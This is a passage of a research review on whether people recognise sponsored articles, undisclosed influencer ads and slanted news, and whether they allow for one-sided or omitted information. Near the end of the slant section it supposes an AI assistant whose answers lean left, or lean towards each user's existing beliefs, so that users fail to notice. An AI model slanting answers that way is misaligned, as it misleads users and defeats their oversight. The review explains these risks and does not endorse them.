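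Recognising the ad may not have caused all of these differences. People who recognised it also felt warmer towards journalism, rating it at 60, compared with 51 among those who didn't. Amazeen and Wojdynski suggest that spotting fake journalism makes people appreciate the real thing. A simpler explanation is that people who already liked journalism, and knew more about it, were better at spotting the ad. If so, the other differences may also partly reflect how the two groups differed before they saw it. The researchers' comparisons didn't adjust for age or education.

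Some studies find the opposite effect on credibility. Mule's students rated the news site as more credible if they recognised the ad, and *Knowledge is Power*, which reports another experiment, found that people who understood what kind of content they were reading gave higher credibility ratings. This is possibly because readers object more to feeling tricked than to the advertising itself. That would fit the second paper on the banking survey, which found that readers were most receptive to the ad when the publisher was more open about its commercial nature.

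The studies agree more closely about readers who don't recognise the ad. In the banking study, these readers viewed the publisher no differently from people who saw an ordinary article with a display ad. In the ice cream study, the label alone did not change people's view of the article, and only those who recognised the ad thought less of the article. A publisher that uses a faint label can therefore keep the advertiser's money with little harm to its reputation, at least after a single article.

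Recognising the ad also hurt readers' attitudes to an invented news site, UpdateNews.com, more than their attitudes to the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal. Readers were more likely to spot the ad on the invented site, too. Among those who said they had seen advertising, 67% on the invented site identified the article as an ad, compared with 41% on the newspapers' sites. So readers may be less likely to suspect an ad on a site they trust, which is worrying if people come to trust an AI assistant in the same way.

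Amazeen brings this research together in her book *Content Confusion* (2025). The book contradicts the advertising executive David Ogilvy, according to *These ads are poisoning trust in media* (2025) in ExxonKnews, a newsletter critical of fossil fuel advertising. Ogilvy wrote in 1963 that ads made to look like editorial pages attract about 50% more readers, and that there was no evidence that the public resented the trick. Judging by these experiments, he was right about most readers, because they don't notice the trick, but those who do notice may resent it. Boston University (2025) says that the book also describes effects on how people see the real journalism next to a native ad, so reporters who had nothing to do with the ad may also lose some of their readers' trust.

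## Do followers recognise influencers' paid posts?

Instagram users can pick out about two-thirds of influencers' ads when researchers ask them to. Readers recognise sponsored articles far less often. But Instagram users also suspect some unpaid posts, and most paid posts on social media probably carry no disclosure.

An influencer's ad also comes from someone the follower may feel they know. *The effects of the standardized instagram disclosure for micro- and meso-influencers* (Boerman, 2020) discusses parasocial interaction, the illusion of a personal relationship with a media figure. The illusion grows as followers see details of the influencer's life and get chances to talk to them. Readers of the Bank of America article had no such relationship with the bank. A follower may take an influencer's praise for a dress as advice from a friend, and so not suspect that it was paid for.

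### How much sponsorship goes undisclosed?

Undisclosed ads are hard to count because they look like unpaid posts. Researchers can find some of them by searching for evidence of payment, such as affiliate links, which are customised web addresses that earn the poster a commission on sales. Mathur, Narayanan and Chetty (2018), in *Endorsements on Social Media*, looked for these links in 515,999 YouTube videos and 2.1 million Pinterest pins (images that link to a web page). They found the links in 3,472 videos and 18,237 pins. Only 10.5% of those videos and 7.0% of those pins had a disclosure in the description.

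This method leaves little doubt that the person posting stood to gain, but it can miss disclosures. Mathur and colleagues checked what was said and shown in only 20 of the videos. They found no disclosures in those 20, but that is compatible with as many as 14% of all the videos having one. They also searched only the English descriptions, a little under two-thirds of the total. They describe their percentages as shares of all affiliate content. If that includes the descriptions they didn't search, the rates for English descriptions are about 16% for videos and 11% for pins, which are still very low. A bigger limitation is that affiliate links are only one kind of sponsorship, and the data are from 2017.

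Ershov, He and Seiler (2025), in *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, used the language of posts to estimate how much sponsorship of all kinds there was on Twitter. They collected 101.5 million posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned one of 268 brands. Only 773,393 had a disclosure such as #ad. To find hidden ads among the rest, they trained a program to tell the disclosed ads from casual posts. They chose casual posts that contained common phrases such as "laugh out loud" and no phrases typical of ads, such as "use code".

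The program classified 24% of the remaining posts as ads. In tests it had correctly flagged 89.2% of disclosed ads but also 8.2% of casual posts, so Ershov and colleagues corrected for its mistakes. If a share *s* of the posts are really ads, the program should flag

0.892*s* + 0.082(1 − *s*)

of them. Setting this equal to 0.24 gives an *s* of about 20%. That implies 19 million undisclosed ads, or 96% of all sponsored posts.

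The 8.2% figure is the weak point because it comes from unusually casual posts. A customer delighted with her new trainers may sound much more like an advertiser than someone who writes "laugh out loud" does. If the program wrongly flagged 24% of ordinary posts, it would have produced the same result even with no hidden ads.

Ershov and colleagues therefore retrained the program, replacing the casual posts with a random selection of unlabelled ones. Some of these must be hidden ads, so the program should miss some ads and underestimate the undisclosed share. The estimate was still 82%. They call this a lower bound but concede that they can't test their assumptions about how the language of hidden ads differs from that of disclosed ones.

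I trust the general conclusion more than the exact figure, because so few posts had a label. Even if advertisers had paid for only one in 100 of the unlabelled posts, 57% of sponsored posts would have been undisclosed.

National authorities have also checked influencers by hand. The European Commission reports that they examined posts by 576 influencers and found commercial content from 558. Only 112 of the 558 (20%) systematically disclosed it. Because this counts influencers rather than posts, someone who labelled nine ads out of ten would presumably be in the other 80%. The Commission doesn't say how the authorities chose the influencers. ICPEN, a network of consumer protection agencies, reports in *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities* that at least 383 of the influencers had more than 100,000 followers.

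Some of the undisclosed content may have been fairly obvious advertising, because 40% of the influencers promoted their own products or brands. However, the European Commission's *Commission and consumer authorities look into business practices of influencers* (2023) announced the checks in advance, which gave influencers time to correct their posts.

Disclosure seems better where the rules are strict. Ershov and colleagues cite a study of German Instagram influencers that put the undisclosed share at 40% to 60%. Germany was also the exception in *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (2024), where a classifier labelled 12.3% of all posts in several countries as undisclosed ads. *Across Platforms and Languages* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2024) studied 150 influencers registered with the Dutch media regulator and found that the bigger ones did not necessarily follow the rules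 better.

### Do labels help when influencers use them?

Labels help followers recognise paid posts if the wording is explicit. Evans and colleagues (2017) showed 237 students an influencer's Instagram ad with either no label or the label "SP" (short for "sponsored"), "Sponsored" or "Paid Ad". According to Boerman, only "Paid Ad" increased recognition.

Boerman tested the label that Instagram introduced in 2017, "Paid partnership with" followed by the brand's name. She showed 192 Instagram users a post by one of two real fashion influencers, wearing a dress with the brand tagged. Half of the posts had the label above the picture. Participants then rated how far they agreed that the post was an advertisement, from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.08 without the label and 5.70 with it. Of those who saw the label, 66% remembered it, while 11% of the others wrongly remembered seeing one.

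Even without the label, the average was well above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that many participants recognised the ad from the post itself. But Boerman didn't include an unpaid post for comparison, so her participants might have given similar ratings to any picture of a well-dressed influencer. Whether the influencer had 9,000 or 300,000 followers made no difference.

Mathur and colleagues tested the disclosures they had found on YouTube and Pinterest. They showed 1,791 people a video or pin and then its description, with or without a disclosure. Later they showed participants the disclosure on its own and asked what it meant.

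| Type of disclosure | Understood it, YouTube | Understood it, Pinterest |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions an affiliate link | 65% | 50% |
| Asks viewers to support the channel | 86% | – |
| Explains that the creator earns a commission | 95% | 95% |

The explanation was the clearest disclosure and also the rarest. It appeared with about 2% of the affiliate content on each site.

People can miss a disclosure that they would understand if they read it. On Pinterest, about 60% of people who saw no disclosure thought that the creator probably had a relationship with the seller, compared with nearly 75% of those who saw an explanatory disclosure. On YouTube, none of the disclosures had a detectable effect. Many people may not have read them, because YouTube descriptions are typically 14 lines long, compared with one line on Pinterest.

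The Pinterest explanation also reduced the share of participants who thought the creator moderately or strongly favoured the product, from about 75% to 50%. Participants' own opinions of the product didn't measurably change.

The largest survey, Ipsos MORI's *Research on the Labelling of Influencer Advertising* (2019), used real social media posts and was commissioned by the UK's advertising regulator. About 1,600 adults looked at 12 posts for ten seconds each and rated them from 1 ("definitely not an advert") to 10 ("definitely an advert"). On average, 32% said that influencers' original ads were definitely ads. Adding or moving a label raised this share for all eight ads tested, but the best versions averaged only 41%. For two ordinary brand ads, the shares were 56% and 66%.

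These figures look low partly because "definitely" is a strict standard. Someone who chose 8 out of 10 had probably recognised the ad well enough to be wary of it. The comparison with brand ads is more useful, because participants judged both on the same scale and were clearly less sure about the influencers' posts.

### Can people recognise an ad without a label?

*Understanding which cues people use to identify influencer marketing on Instagram* (Boerman and Müller, 2022) provides the best evidence because it tested paid and unpaid posts together. In the study, 67 Instagram users, mostly students, watched a four-minute video that imitated scrolling through a feed of 50 real posts, 25 of them commercial. They then looked at small versions of the pictures, without captions or labels, and selected the ones they thought were ads. They therefore had to remember the captions and labels or judge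 by the picture.

They identified 67.9% of the commercial posts and wrongly selected 17.3% of the others, which gives a d′ of 1.4. For sponsored articles, d′ was between 0.1 and 1.2. Instagram users seem to have learned that influencers advertise. In Ipsos MORI's survey, 80% of people knew, or thought they knew, that brands paid some people for mentions.

The researchers told participants to look for ads, which made ads easier to spot than on Instagram. Half of the posts were ads, an unusually high share. At the same hit and false alarm rates, people viewing a feed with 10 ads in every 100 posts would correctly suspect about 7 posts of being ads and wrongly suspect about 16.

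Participants seem to have relied heavily on brands to recognise paid posts. Eye tracking showed that they looked longest at brand tags in the pictures (261 milliseconds on average) and at the "Paid partnership" label (236). They spent only 58 milliseconds on #ad at the start of a caption, and 63% never looked at it. In a second experiment, with 371 people, Boerman and Müller found that the presence of a brand, the type of influencer and disclosures all affected recognition.

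A visible brand can also lead people to mistake an unpaid post for an ad. One supposedly unpaid post showed an influencer on a bench with the Nike logo visible on his shoes, and 60% of participants thought it was an ad. But so much sponsorship is undisclosed that it is hard to be certain an influencer's post was unpaid, so a few of the answers counted as false alarms in this experiment may have been correct.

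The text of a post also gives people clues. Ershov and colleagues removed the hashtags from disclosed Twitter ads and asked active Twitter users whether the posts were sponsored. They report that 34% of respondents couldn't identify them correctly. This result is less encouraging than it sounds, because the test included no unpaid posts and guessing would have been right half the time.

How easily people recognise an ad probably depends a good deal on its tone. In a small trial for the same project, ten people judged each of four ads without its hashtag. Six recognised that a post offering 25% off a face serum was an ad, but only one recognised a post praising recipes made with Snickers. Ten people are too few to show that the discount made the difference, but an ad that sounds like a friend talking about food would plausibly be harder to spot than one offering a discount.

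### Do people suspect too much?

Some people appear to think that almost any mention of a product is marketing. Ipsos MORI described six situations to participants and asked them to choose a term for each. In one, no brand had paid the person posting or supplied the item, yet only 36% called it a "normal post" and a majority chose an advertising or marketing term. When a brand was involved, 4% to 6% chose "normal post".

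The choice of terms may have encouraged this, and describing a situation isn't the same as judging a real post. But Oprea also concludes, in a literature review, that consumers often mistake unpaid posts for advertising. Such general suspicion protects people from some hidden ads but makes honest recommendations less useful.

### How much do we know about real followers?

Little of this evidence concerns followers. Only 16 of Boerman's 192 participants followed the influencer whose post they saw. Participants on average rated their parasocial interaction with her at 2.8 out of 7, so the experiment didn't reproduce the feeling of friendship that is supposed to make influencers persuasive. The label had no detectable effect on that rating, but participants felt little connection to her that it could have weakened.

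Real followers could be better or worse than strangers at recognising ads. They know how the influencer normally writes, and they may notice when she repeatedly praises the same brand. But they may also trust her too much to consider whether a post is paid, just as readers were less likely to spot an ad on a newspaper's site than on an invented site.

The evidence on children is thin too. Ipsos MORI surveyed 301 teenagers aged 13 to 17, and 47% said they were definitely aware that brands pay influencers, compared with 54% of adults. The teenagers were also less confident than adults about explaining what labels meant. The gap in awareness is modest, and the survey measured only what teenagers say they know. It doesn't show how younger children would judge content such as toy reviews.

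Most of these experiments also used still images or text, and Boerman collected her data in 2017 and 2019. Since then, influencers have moved towards video, and users may have learned more. David Franklyn, who worked with Hyman on the native advertising study, has also studied posts on Instagram and TikTok. In *Can social media users tell when they're being advertised to?*, he told Fronteras Desk that "some people can, some people can't", depending on the content.

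Regulators nevertheless depend on followers to report hidden ads. Ershov and colleagues say that the FTC learns of new cases mainly through consumer complaints, which makes it much more likely to catch popular influencers than obscure ones. This form of user oversight has not achieved much so far. They estimate that the undisclosed share of the average brand's ads fell only from 98% in 2014 to 94% in 2021, even though the rules became stricter.

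## Can people tell when news is slanted?

People can tell slanted news from balanced news to some extent, especially when the slant is against their own side. But they also see slant in balanced reports, and their trust in a report depends more on the outlet's name than on the text.

### What would an unslanted report look like?

Since slant is less clear-cut than payment, researchers first have to choose a baseline, a standard for what counts as balanced.

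Many studies of whether people notice slanted news rely on trained coders, who mark the words or sentences they consider biased. Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, had three researchers do this for short news statements. One statement called the Democrats "Team Blue" and said they had made "a risky bet". All three coders marked those words, but only two marked "curdling", which described the economy. Across all the statements, the three agreed on 119 words and had to discuss another 97 that only two of them had marked. Their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A reader who doesn't mark a word the coders classed as biased may therefore have noticed it and judged it acceptable, as one of the coders may have done.

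Researchers can also compare a report with partisan language by counting phrases that one political camp uses much more than the other. A computer can do this for millions of articles, but the count only shows whose vocabulary a reporter uses, and a report can be unfair in neutral words. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Media Literacy* (Spinde, Wu and colleagues, 2024), pointing out such phrases made readers slightly worse at finding the sentences that coders considered biased. Phrase counts and coders' judgments therefore seem to measure different things.

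A politically balanced panel is another option, because the leanings of its left-wing and right-wing members should roughly cancel out. But this finds the midpoint of opinion, which isn't necessarily where the truth lies. Ratings of whole outlets are cruder still, because a right-wing outlet can publish an unslanted report. Several experiments take these ratings from AllSides, a website that sorts American outlets into five categories from left to right.

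Finally, some researchers prepare a balanced article by including the same number of arguments for each side. This is fair only if both sides have equally good arguments.

Researchers can learn a good deal without any baseline, though, by showing the same report to people who disagree with each other.

### Opposed viewers, same broadcasts

In September 1982, Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Lebanon, and American television discussed how far Israel was responsible. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 36 minutes of this coverage to 144 Stanford students, of whom 68 were pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and 49 had neutral or mixed feelings.

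| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, from 1 (against Israel) to 9 (for Israel) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought the programmes favoured the other, a pattern later researchers call the hostile media effect. The two sides' ratings were 3.8 points apart, so their errors must add up to at least 3.8 points, wherever the coverage really stood on the scale.

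The students all watched the same coverage, but their sympathies predicted how they judged it. This is a failure to tell slanted coverage from balanced coverage. If viewers see even balanced coverage as hostile, their complaints about it are false alarms, and such complaints are weak evidence of whether a programme is slanted.

Vallone and colleagues couldn't prove that the coverage was balanced, because they had no objective measure of fairness. Even the neutral students rated it as somewhat anti-Israel. But only the neutral students who knew little about the conflict agreed with the pro-Israeli students about the coverage, while the better-informed ones rated it about midway between the two camps. The experiment included no clearly slanted broadcast, so it can't provide a hit rate or a d′.

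The disagreement seems to have had two causes. First, each side judged fairness against its own view of the facts. A viewer who thinks the facts overwhelmingly support Israel will find an even-handed report unfair to Israel. This isn't necessarily irrational, since an even-handed report really is misleading if one side is right. Second, the two sides perceived or remembered different content, as their counts of favourable references show. The two sides still disagreed about fairness after the researchers adjusted for these differences, which suggests that both explanations are partly right.

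Knowledge didn't help students judge slant. In both camps, those who considered themselves better informed saw more bias against their side. Someone who knows a lot about a conflict can notice more of what a report left out, but is also more practised at arguing for one side. With sponsored articles, by contrast, people who knew more about journalism were more likely to recognise the advertising.

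### How common is the hostile media effect?

The Stanford result is unusually strong. The published statistics imply that the two camps' average ratings were about 2.3 standard deviations apart. Vallone and colleagues had recruited members of pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations, who presumably cared a great deal. Their earlier pilot studies, in which supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan judged articles about the 1980 election, found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Those studies took place after the election, and few participants felt strongly about either candidate.

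The average effect in later experiments is smaller but still substantial. Krismer's master's thesis, *The Hostile Media Effect* (2020), combined 46 results from 23 studies and found an average difference of 0.67 standard deviations. If you asked one randomly chosen person from each camp about the same report, they would differ in the expected direction about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Krismer found no sign that journals had exaggerated the effect by publishing only successful studies.

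He also criticises the methods of an earlier meta-analysis by Hansen and Kim, which combined 34 studies and found a correlation of 0.296. But that correlation converts to about 0.62 standard deviations, so the two analyses have very similar results.

Liberals and conservatives seem about equally prone to partisan bias. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined studies of partisan bias on many topics and found average correlations of 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives.

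### The outlet's name or the text?

Outside experiments like these, readers usually know who published a report. Gallup/Knight Foundation's *An Online Experimental Platform to Assess Trust in the Media* (2018) describes a website built to separate the effect of the outlet's name from the effect of the text. On the site, 3,432 people rated how trustworthy recent articles from seven outlets were, using a five-point scale. About half of the raters could see each outlet's name.

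The table shows how far apart Democrats' and Republicans' average ratings were, for people who saw the articles without pictures.

| Outlet | Gap with name hidden | Gap with name shown |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 0.05 | 1.85 |
| Breitbart News | 0.13 | 2.41 |
| Media Matters | 0.80 | 2.13 |
| The Associated Press | 0.91 | 1.64 |
| The New York Times | 1.00 | 2.14 |
| Vox | 1.36 | 2.08 |
| 100PercentFedUp | 1.49 | 2.81 |

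With the outlet's name hidden, Democrats rated Fox News articles 3.26 and Republicans rated them 3.31. When the name was shown, the Democrats' rating fell to 2.10 and the Republicans' rose to 3.95.

Averaged over the seven outlets, the gap was 0.82 with the names hidden and 2.15 with them shown, so about 38% of the gap was there without the names.

Gallup/Knight Foundation's *NewsLens 2020* (2021) repeated the test during the 2020 presidential campaign, with 1,550 users and 11 outlets. Partisans rated articles from friendly outlets 1.37 stars higher than articles from hostile ones when they could see the names, and 0.51 stars higher when they couldn't. Hiding the names therefore left 37% of the gap, almost exactly the same share as in the earlier test. Nearly all the effect of the names came from lower ratings of hostile outlets, which averaged 3.63 with the name hidden and 2.83 with it shown.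 Ratings of friendly outlets hardly changed.

These ratings measured trust or quality, not slant. A reader might distrust Breitbart because of its past mistakes, and the 62% isn't all prejudice, because an outlet's record is evidence about its next article. Someone who knows that an outlet often leaves out inconvenient facts should be more suspicious of an article than they would be from the text alone.

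The Fox result also has two possible explanations. The articles may have been straightforward reports, which Democrats were right to trust before they saw the name, or they may have been slanted and Democrats didn't notice. Users also chose which articles to read, and only about 14% of the people Gallup invited in the first study rated anything.

Changing only the news outlet named on a report gives a cleaner comparison, because any difference in ratings must come from the name. In *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions*, Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz (2022) gave 817 Americans short, neutral reports labelled as coming from either CNN or Fox News. Participants rated how biased the coverage was on a scale from 0 to 4.

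In one experiment, participants rated a news report about a police officer killing a civilian. When the report carried CNN's name, the most conservative participants rated it about one point more biased than the most liberal did, after adjusting for their earlier opinions of the outlets and the police. When it carried Fox's name, the difference was about 0.1 points. When the report instead described an officer saving someone's life, changing the outlet's name did not significantly change the political gap. The name seems to matter most when the subject is already controversial. A second experiment, about COVID-19 rules, also found that partisans saw bias in neutral coverage from the opposing outlet.

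Readers also judge an article differently when they think AI wrote it. In *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?*, Huh, Kubin and von Sikorski (2025) ran two experiments in which a total of 1,197 Americans read the same balanced article about gun regulation. People who thought AI had written the article found it less hostile than people who thought a journalist had, but only if their attitude to AI was negative or moderate.

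Fewer false alarms are welcome, since the article was balanced. But nobody in these experiments read a slanted article, so the experiments can't show whether readers would also overlook real slant from an AI. If readers assume that machines are neutral, they probably would overlook it, which would be bad for user oversight.

### Telling facts from opinions

Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018) tested a simpler skill that should help readers detect slant. Pew asked 5,035 American adults to sort statements into factual ones, which evidence could prove or disprove, and opinions. The five factual statements included "President Barack Obama was born in the United States", and the five opinions included "Abortion should be legal in most cases".

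The Hill's *Pew study finds Americans can’t tell fact from opinion* reports that 26% of people classified all five factual statements correctly, and 35% did so for all five opinion statements. The headline is too harsh, because someone guessing at random would get all five right only about 3% of the time.

Pew's summary also understates the results by calling them only a little better than guessing. The following rates are averages of the published percentages for the ten statements. A hit means recognising an opinion, and a false alarm means calling a factual statement an opinion.

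| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 72% | 29% | 1.1 |
| Republicans | 71% | 37% | 0.9 |

These d′ values are about as high as the best result for sponsored articles, where online workers scored 1.2.

People were more likely to mistake an opinion for a fact when it suited their side. Democrats mistook 31% of left-leaning opinions for facts, but only 22% of right-leaning ones. Republicans did so with 42% of right-leaning opinions and 15% of left-leaning ones. Half of Republicans, for example, classified the statement that illegal immigrants are "a very big problem" as factual. Pew tested only two opinions of each kind, so the difference between the parties may depend on which statements it chose.

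Some of these people may have taken "factual" to mean "true". Pew Research Center told them to call a statement factual whether or not they thought it was accurate, but one of the researchers told NPR (2018) that Pew hadn't defined the terms. Pew also found that at least eight in ten of the people who took an opinion for a fact thought it was accurate.

Pew also attributed a separate set of statements to news outlets, and the names made little difference to how people classified them. The one exception was that Republicans correctly classified factual statements attributed to Fox 77% of the time, compared with 69% for Democrats. Outlet names therefore seem to influence answers to a narrow question about a single sentence much less than general judgements of trust.

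Telling facts from opinions is only part of detecting slant, since a slanted report may contain no opinions at all.

### Can readers point to the biased words?

Hinterreiter and colleagues asked 214 Americans to read six short statements about abortion and click on every biased word. Participants had first read an explanation of biased language, with examples. Most had also practised on other statements with some kind of visual aid, but 31 had received no aid.

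Those 31 people found only 25% of the words that the coders had marked, but 77% of the words they clicked on were among those marked. The published figures imply that they clicked on only a few per cent of the unbiased words. Their d′ was about 1.0. For all 214 participants, the hit rate was 32% and the average d′ was 1.1.

These readers were reluctant to call a word biased. They missed most of the biased words but were usually right about the ones they marked. The Stanford students, by contrast, readily called a whole set of broadcasts biased. The participants and materials were very different, but the task may also explain part of the contrast, because it's easier to feel that a programme is hostile than to find the particular words that make it so. A developer who collects complaints about slant might get more reliable ones by asking users to mark the slanted passage.

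The hit rates are probably a little too high, because the researchers excluded 12 people who had called statements biased but never marked a word. But the coders disagreed among themselves, which limited how well anyone could score.

Judging whole articles seems to be harder. In an experiment by Spinde and colleagues, 846 people each compared two articles about gun restrictions, which the researchers had edited so that 3%, 7% or 10% of the words were biased. Readers who got no help with political phrases picked the more biased article 62.7% of the time (a d′ of about 0.5), compared with 50% for guessing. A high threshold for calling an article biased can't explain the low score, because everyone had to choose one. But some pairs differed by only about three biased words per hundred, which few people would notice in ordinary reading.

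Readers also rely heavily on emotional language to judge bias. Hinterreiter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between ratings of how biased and how emotional a statement was. Emotional language is a reasonable clue, but readers who depend on it will tend to miss slant in calm prose, which AI assistants usually write.

### Slant against one's own side

People's judgements of slant still have some value. In the word-marking study, participants rated statements as more biased when the coders had found more biased words in them. Gallup/Knight Foundation found that partisans gave lower ratings to articles from hostile outlets even when they couldn't see the outlets' names, so they must have noticed something in the headlines, pictures or text. They may have been reacting to the choice of subject as much as to the slant.

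Krismer describes another version of the hostile media effect, in which both sides recognise that a report favours one of them, but the favoured side sees less bias. Big Think's *Why the Right and the Left Believe in Media Bias* points out that this version has a different consequence. People who read slanted news from their own side risk accepting it because they don't see the bias, whereas the Stanford students risked rejecting useful information because they saw bias in it.

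The word-marking study found the same weakness in both liberals and conservatives, who were worse at telling biased words from unbiased ones when a statement suited their politics. Liberals did rate such statements as more biased overall, so they may have sensed a slant they couldn't locate. The sample included too few conservatives for a firm comparison between the two groups.

Suppose an assistant's answers lean left for everyone. Conservative users would be the most likely to complain, and some of their complaints would be right, but they would also complain about some balanced answers. Liberal users would mostly not notice the slant. If the assistant instead leaned towards what each user already believed, nobody would be in a good position to notice.

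## Do people allow for slant and for what was left out?

People give less weight to a newspaper's endorsement when it fits the paper's known lean. They are much worse at allowing for information that a source has left out, even when they know they have heard only one side.

Knowing a source's lean can protect readers even when they can't find the biased words in a particular article.

### How much should a reader discount?

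How much readers should discount a source depends on how likely it was to publish the same thing if the truth had been different. Suppose, with invented figures, that a left-leaning newspaper endorses the Democrat in 95% of elections where the Democrat is the better candidate, and in 70% of those where the Republican is better. A reader who knows this and nothing else starts by giving each candidate a 50% chance of being better.

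News that goes against a source's lean should change a reader's estimate much more than news that fits it. If the paper endorses the Democrat, the reader should raise the Democrat's chance only to 58%, which is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70). If it endorses the Republican, the Republican's chance should rise to 86%, which is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05).

Over many elections, the frequent small moves towards the Democrat and the rare large moves towards the Republican cancel out, so the reader's belief averages 50%. A steady, known lean therefore can't push ideal readers towards one side on average. If a slanted source shifts its audience towards its side on average, the audience probably isn't allowing enough for the slant.

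### Newspaper endorsements

Newspaper readers seem to discount endorsements that match their paper's lean. *Media Bias and Influence* (Chiang and Knight, 2011) found that readers became more likely to support a candidate after their newspaper endorsed him, but that endorsements had less influence when they fit the paper's lean. The study used surveys from before the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections, which asked people what newspaper they read and how they planned to vote. According to The Brown Daily Herald (2008), expected endorsements changed less than 1% of voters' preferences, while surprising ones changed up to 3%.

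Part of this gap may arise simply because most readers of a left-leaning paper presumably support the Democrat already, so there are fewer people whom an endorsement of the Democrat could persuade.

The slant in a newspaper's endorsement is also unusually easy to allow for. The newspaper is openly giving its opinion, its readers have often had years to learn its political leaning, and everyone knows which candidate it rejected.

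### What happened when Fox News arrived?

Fox News reached some American towns earlier than others because local cable companies began carrying it at different times. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News effect*, used this to estimate how the channel affected voting. Between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, Republicans gained an extra 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in towns that had Fox. Epstein (2023), a psychologist who studies search engines, told the US Senate that the estimate implied 10,757 votes in Florida, which the Republicans won by 537.

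DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on who counts as a viewer. A narrower definition gives a smaller audience, so the same number of extra votes is a much larger share of it.

The shift towards the Republicans suggests that viewers didn't discount Fox's coverage enough. But in 2000 the channel was only four years old, and some viewers may not yet have known which way it leaned. DellaVigna and Kaplan accept that the effect could have lasted only until viewers learned how far to trust the channel. The result also comes from a single election, and even balanced news might have helped the Republicans that year.

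The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla looked more directly at what a channel leaves out. They paid 304 regular Fox viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and compared them with 459 who kept their usual habits. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), participants had been watching about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% called themselves Republicans. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that the paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week in September 2020.

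The viewers who switched learned new information and became more critical of Donald Trump and other Republican politicians. Broockman said they still liked Trump but thought he could have handled the coronavirus better. He and Kalla attribute this to partisan coverage filtering, which Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, describes as reporting information selectively, according to whether it helps the network's side.

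If these viewers had already allowed for what Fox left out, a month of CNN shouldn't have moved them so predictably in one direction. But CNN selects its stories too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of filling gaps in people's knowledge from the effect of giving them the opposite slant. It may also understate the effect of a real switch, because the researchers didn't tell the paid group to stop watching Fox. As the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction points out, they could have recorded it to watch later.

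### Why are omissions so hard to allow for?

Readers looking for slant can notice a loaded phrase such as "a risky bet", but nothing in the text shows that a story was left out. Every report leaves out nearly everything that happened that day, so an omission isn't suspicious in itself. To correct for it, readers have to remember that something relevant may be missing and then estimate what they would have learned from it.

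People often fail to allow for one-sided information even when someone has just told them what is missing. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave students summaries of legal disputes, including one in which a union representative sued a drugstore for false arrest. The students predicted how many of 20 "jurors", who were other students who had read both sides' arguments, would side with the plaintiff. Some of the students making predictions saw only one side, and the researchers repeatedly reminded them that the jurors had seen both.

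The table gives the average number of votes that students predicted for the plaintiff.

| | Saw plaintiff's side | Saw both sides | Saw defendant's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six written cases | 12.3 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Two cases argued by actors on video | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.7 |

The missing arguments contained no new facts, and students could have worked them out fairly easily from the background information. Yet their predictions leaned towards the side whose arguments they had seen.

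One-sided evidence also made the students slightly more confident. In the written cases, students who saw one side gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes, and it was 10.4 votes wide on average, compared with 11.1 for students who saw both sides. The students who saw one side were no more accurate in their predictions. One side's story is more consistent than two conflicting ones, and people seem to mistake consistency for strong evidence.

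In another experiment, some students first rated how strong they expected the missing arguments to be, then predicted the vote. This cut the average gap between predictions based on the plaintiff's side and those based on the defendant's side from 7.1 votes to 2.7. The students expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker than the ones they had read. The original gap therefore seems to have come more from forgetting to consider the other side than from underrating it.

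People make the same mistake with numbers, even when no one is trying to persuade them. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked participants to estimate the average of a set of numbers after seeing only a selected part of it. A substantial share just averaged the numbers they saw. Many apparently didn't think of the unseen numbers at all, and the mistake was more common when the calculation was more complex. Little (2024) uses this error, known as selection neglect, to explain a variety of political misperceptions.

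### A worked example

Take the numbers 20, 35, 45, 55, 65 and 80, which average 50. A source publishes only the three above 50. Each published number is accurate, but a reader who takes them at face value will estimate the average as

(55 + 65 + 80) / 3 ≈ 67.

Another reader knows that there were six numbers between 0 and 100, and that the source hides any that aren't above 50. The three hidden numbers must then lie between 0 and 50, so 25 is a sensible guess for each. This gives

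(55 + 65 + 80 + 3 × 25) / 6 ≈ 46.

The second reader is wrong by 4, while the first is wrong by 17.

The correction depends on knowing how many numbers are missing. The second reader's estimate would be 56 if she thought the source had hidden only one number, and 35 if she thought it had hidden nine. So knowing which way a source leans isn't enough to correct for the slant, and newspaper readers almost never know how many stories the editors rejected.

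Suppose a rival source publishes only the three lowest numbers. Readers who trust it will estimate the average as 33. The two audiences' estimates will then differ by 33 points, even though neither audience has seen a false number.

### Biased search rankings

A search engine can have much the same effect without removing anything, by putting some pages where few people look. In 2015 Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments on this. Participants read short biographies of the candidates in an election and said how they would vote. They then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine, with 30 real results spread over five pages, and said again how they would vote.

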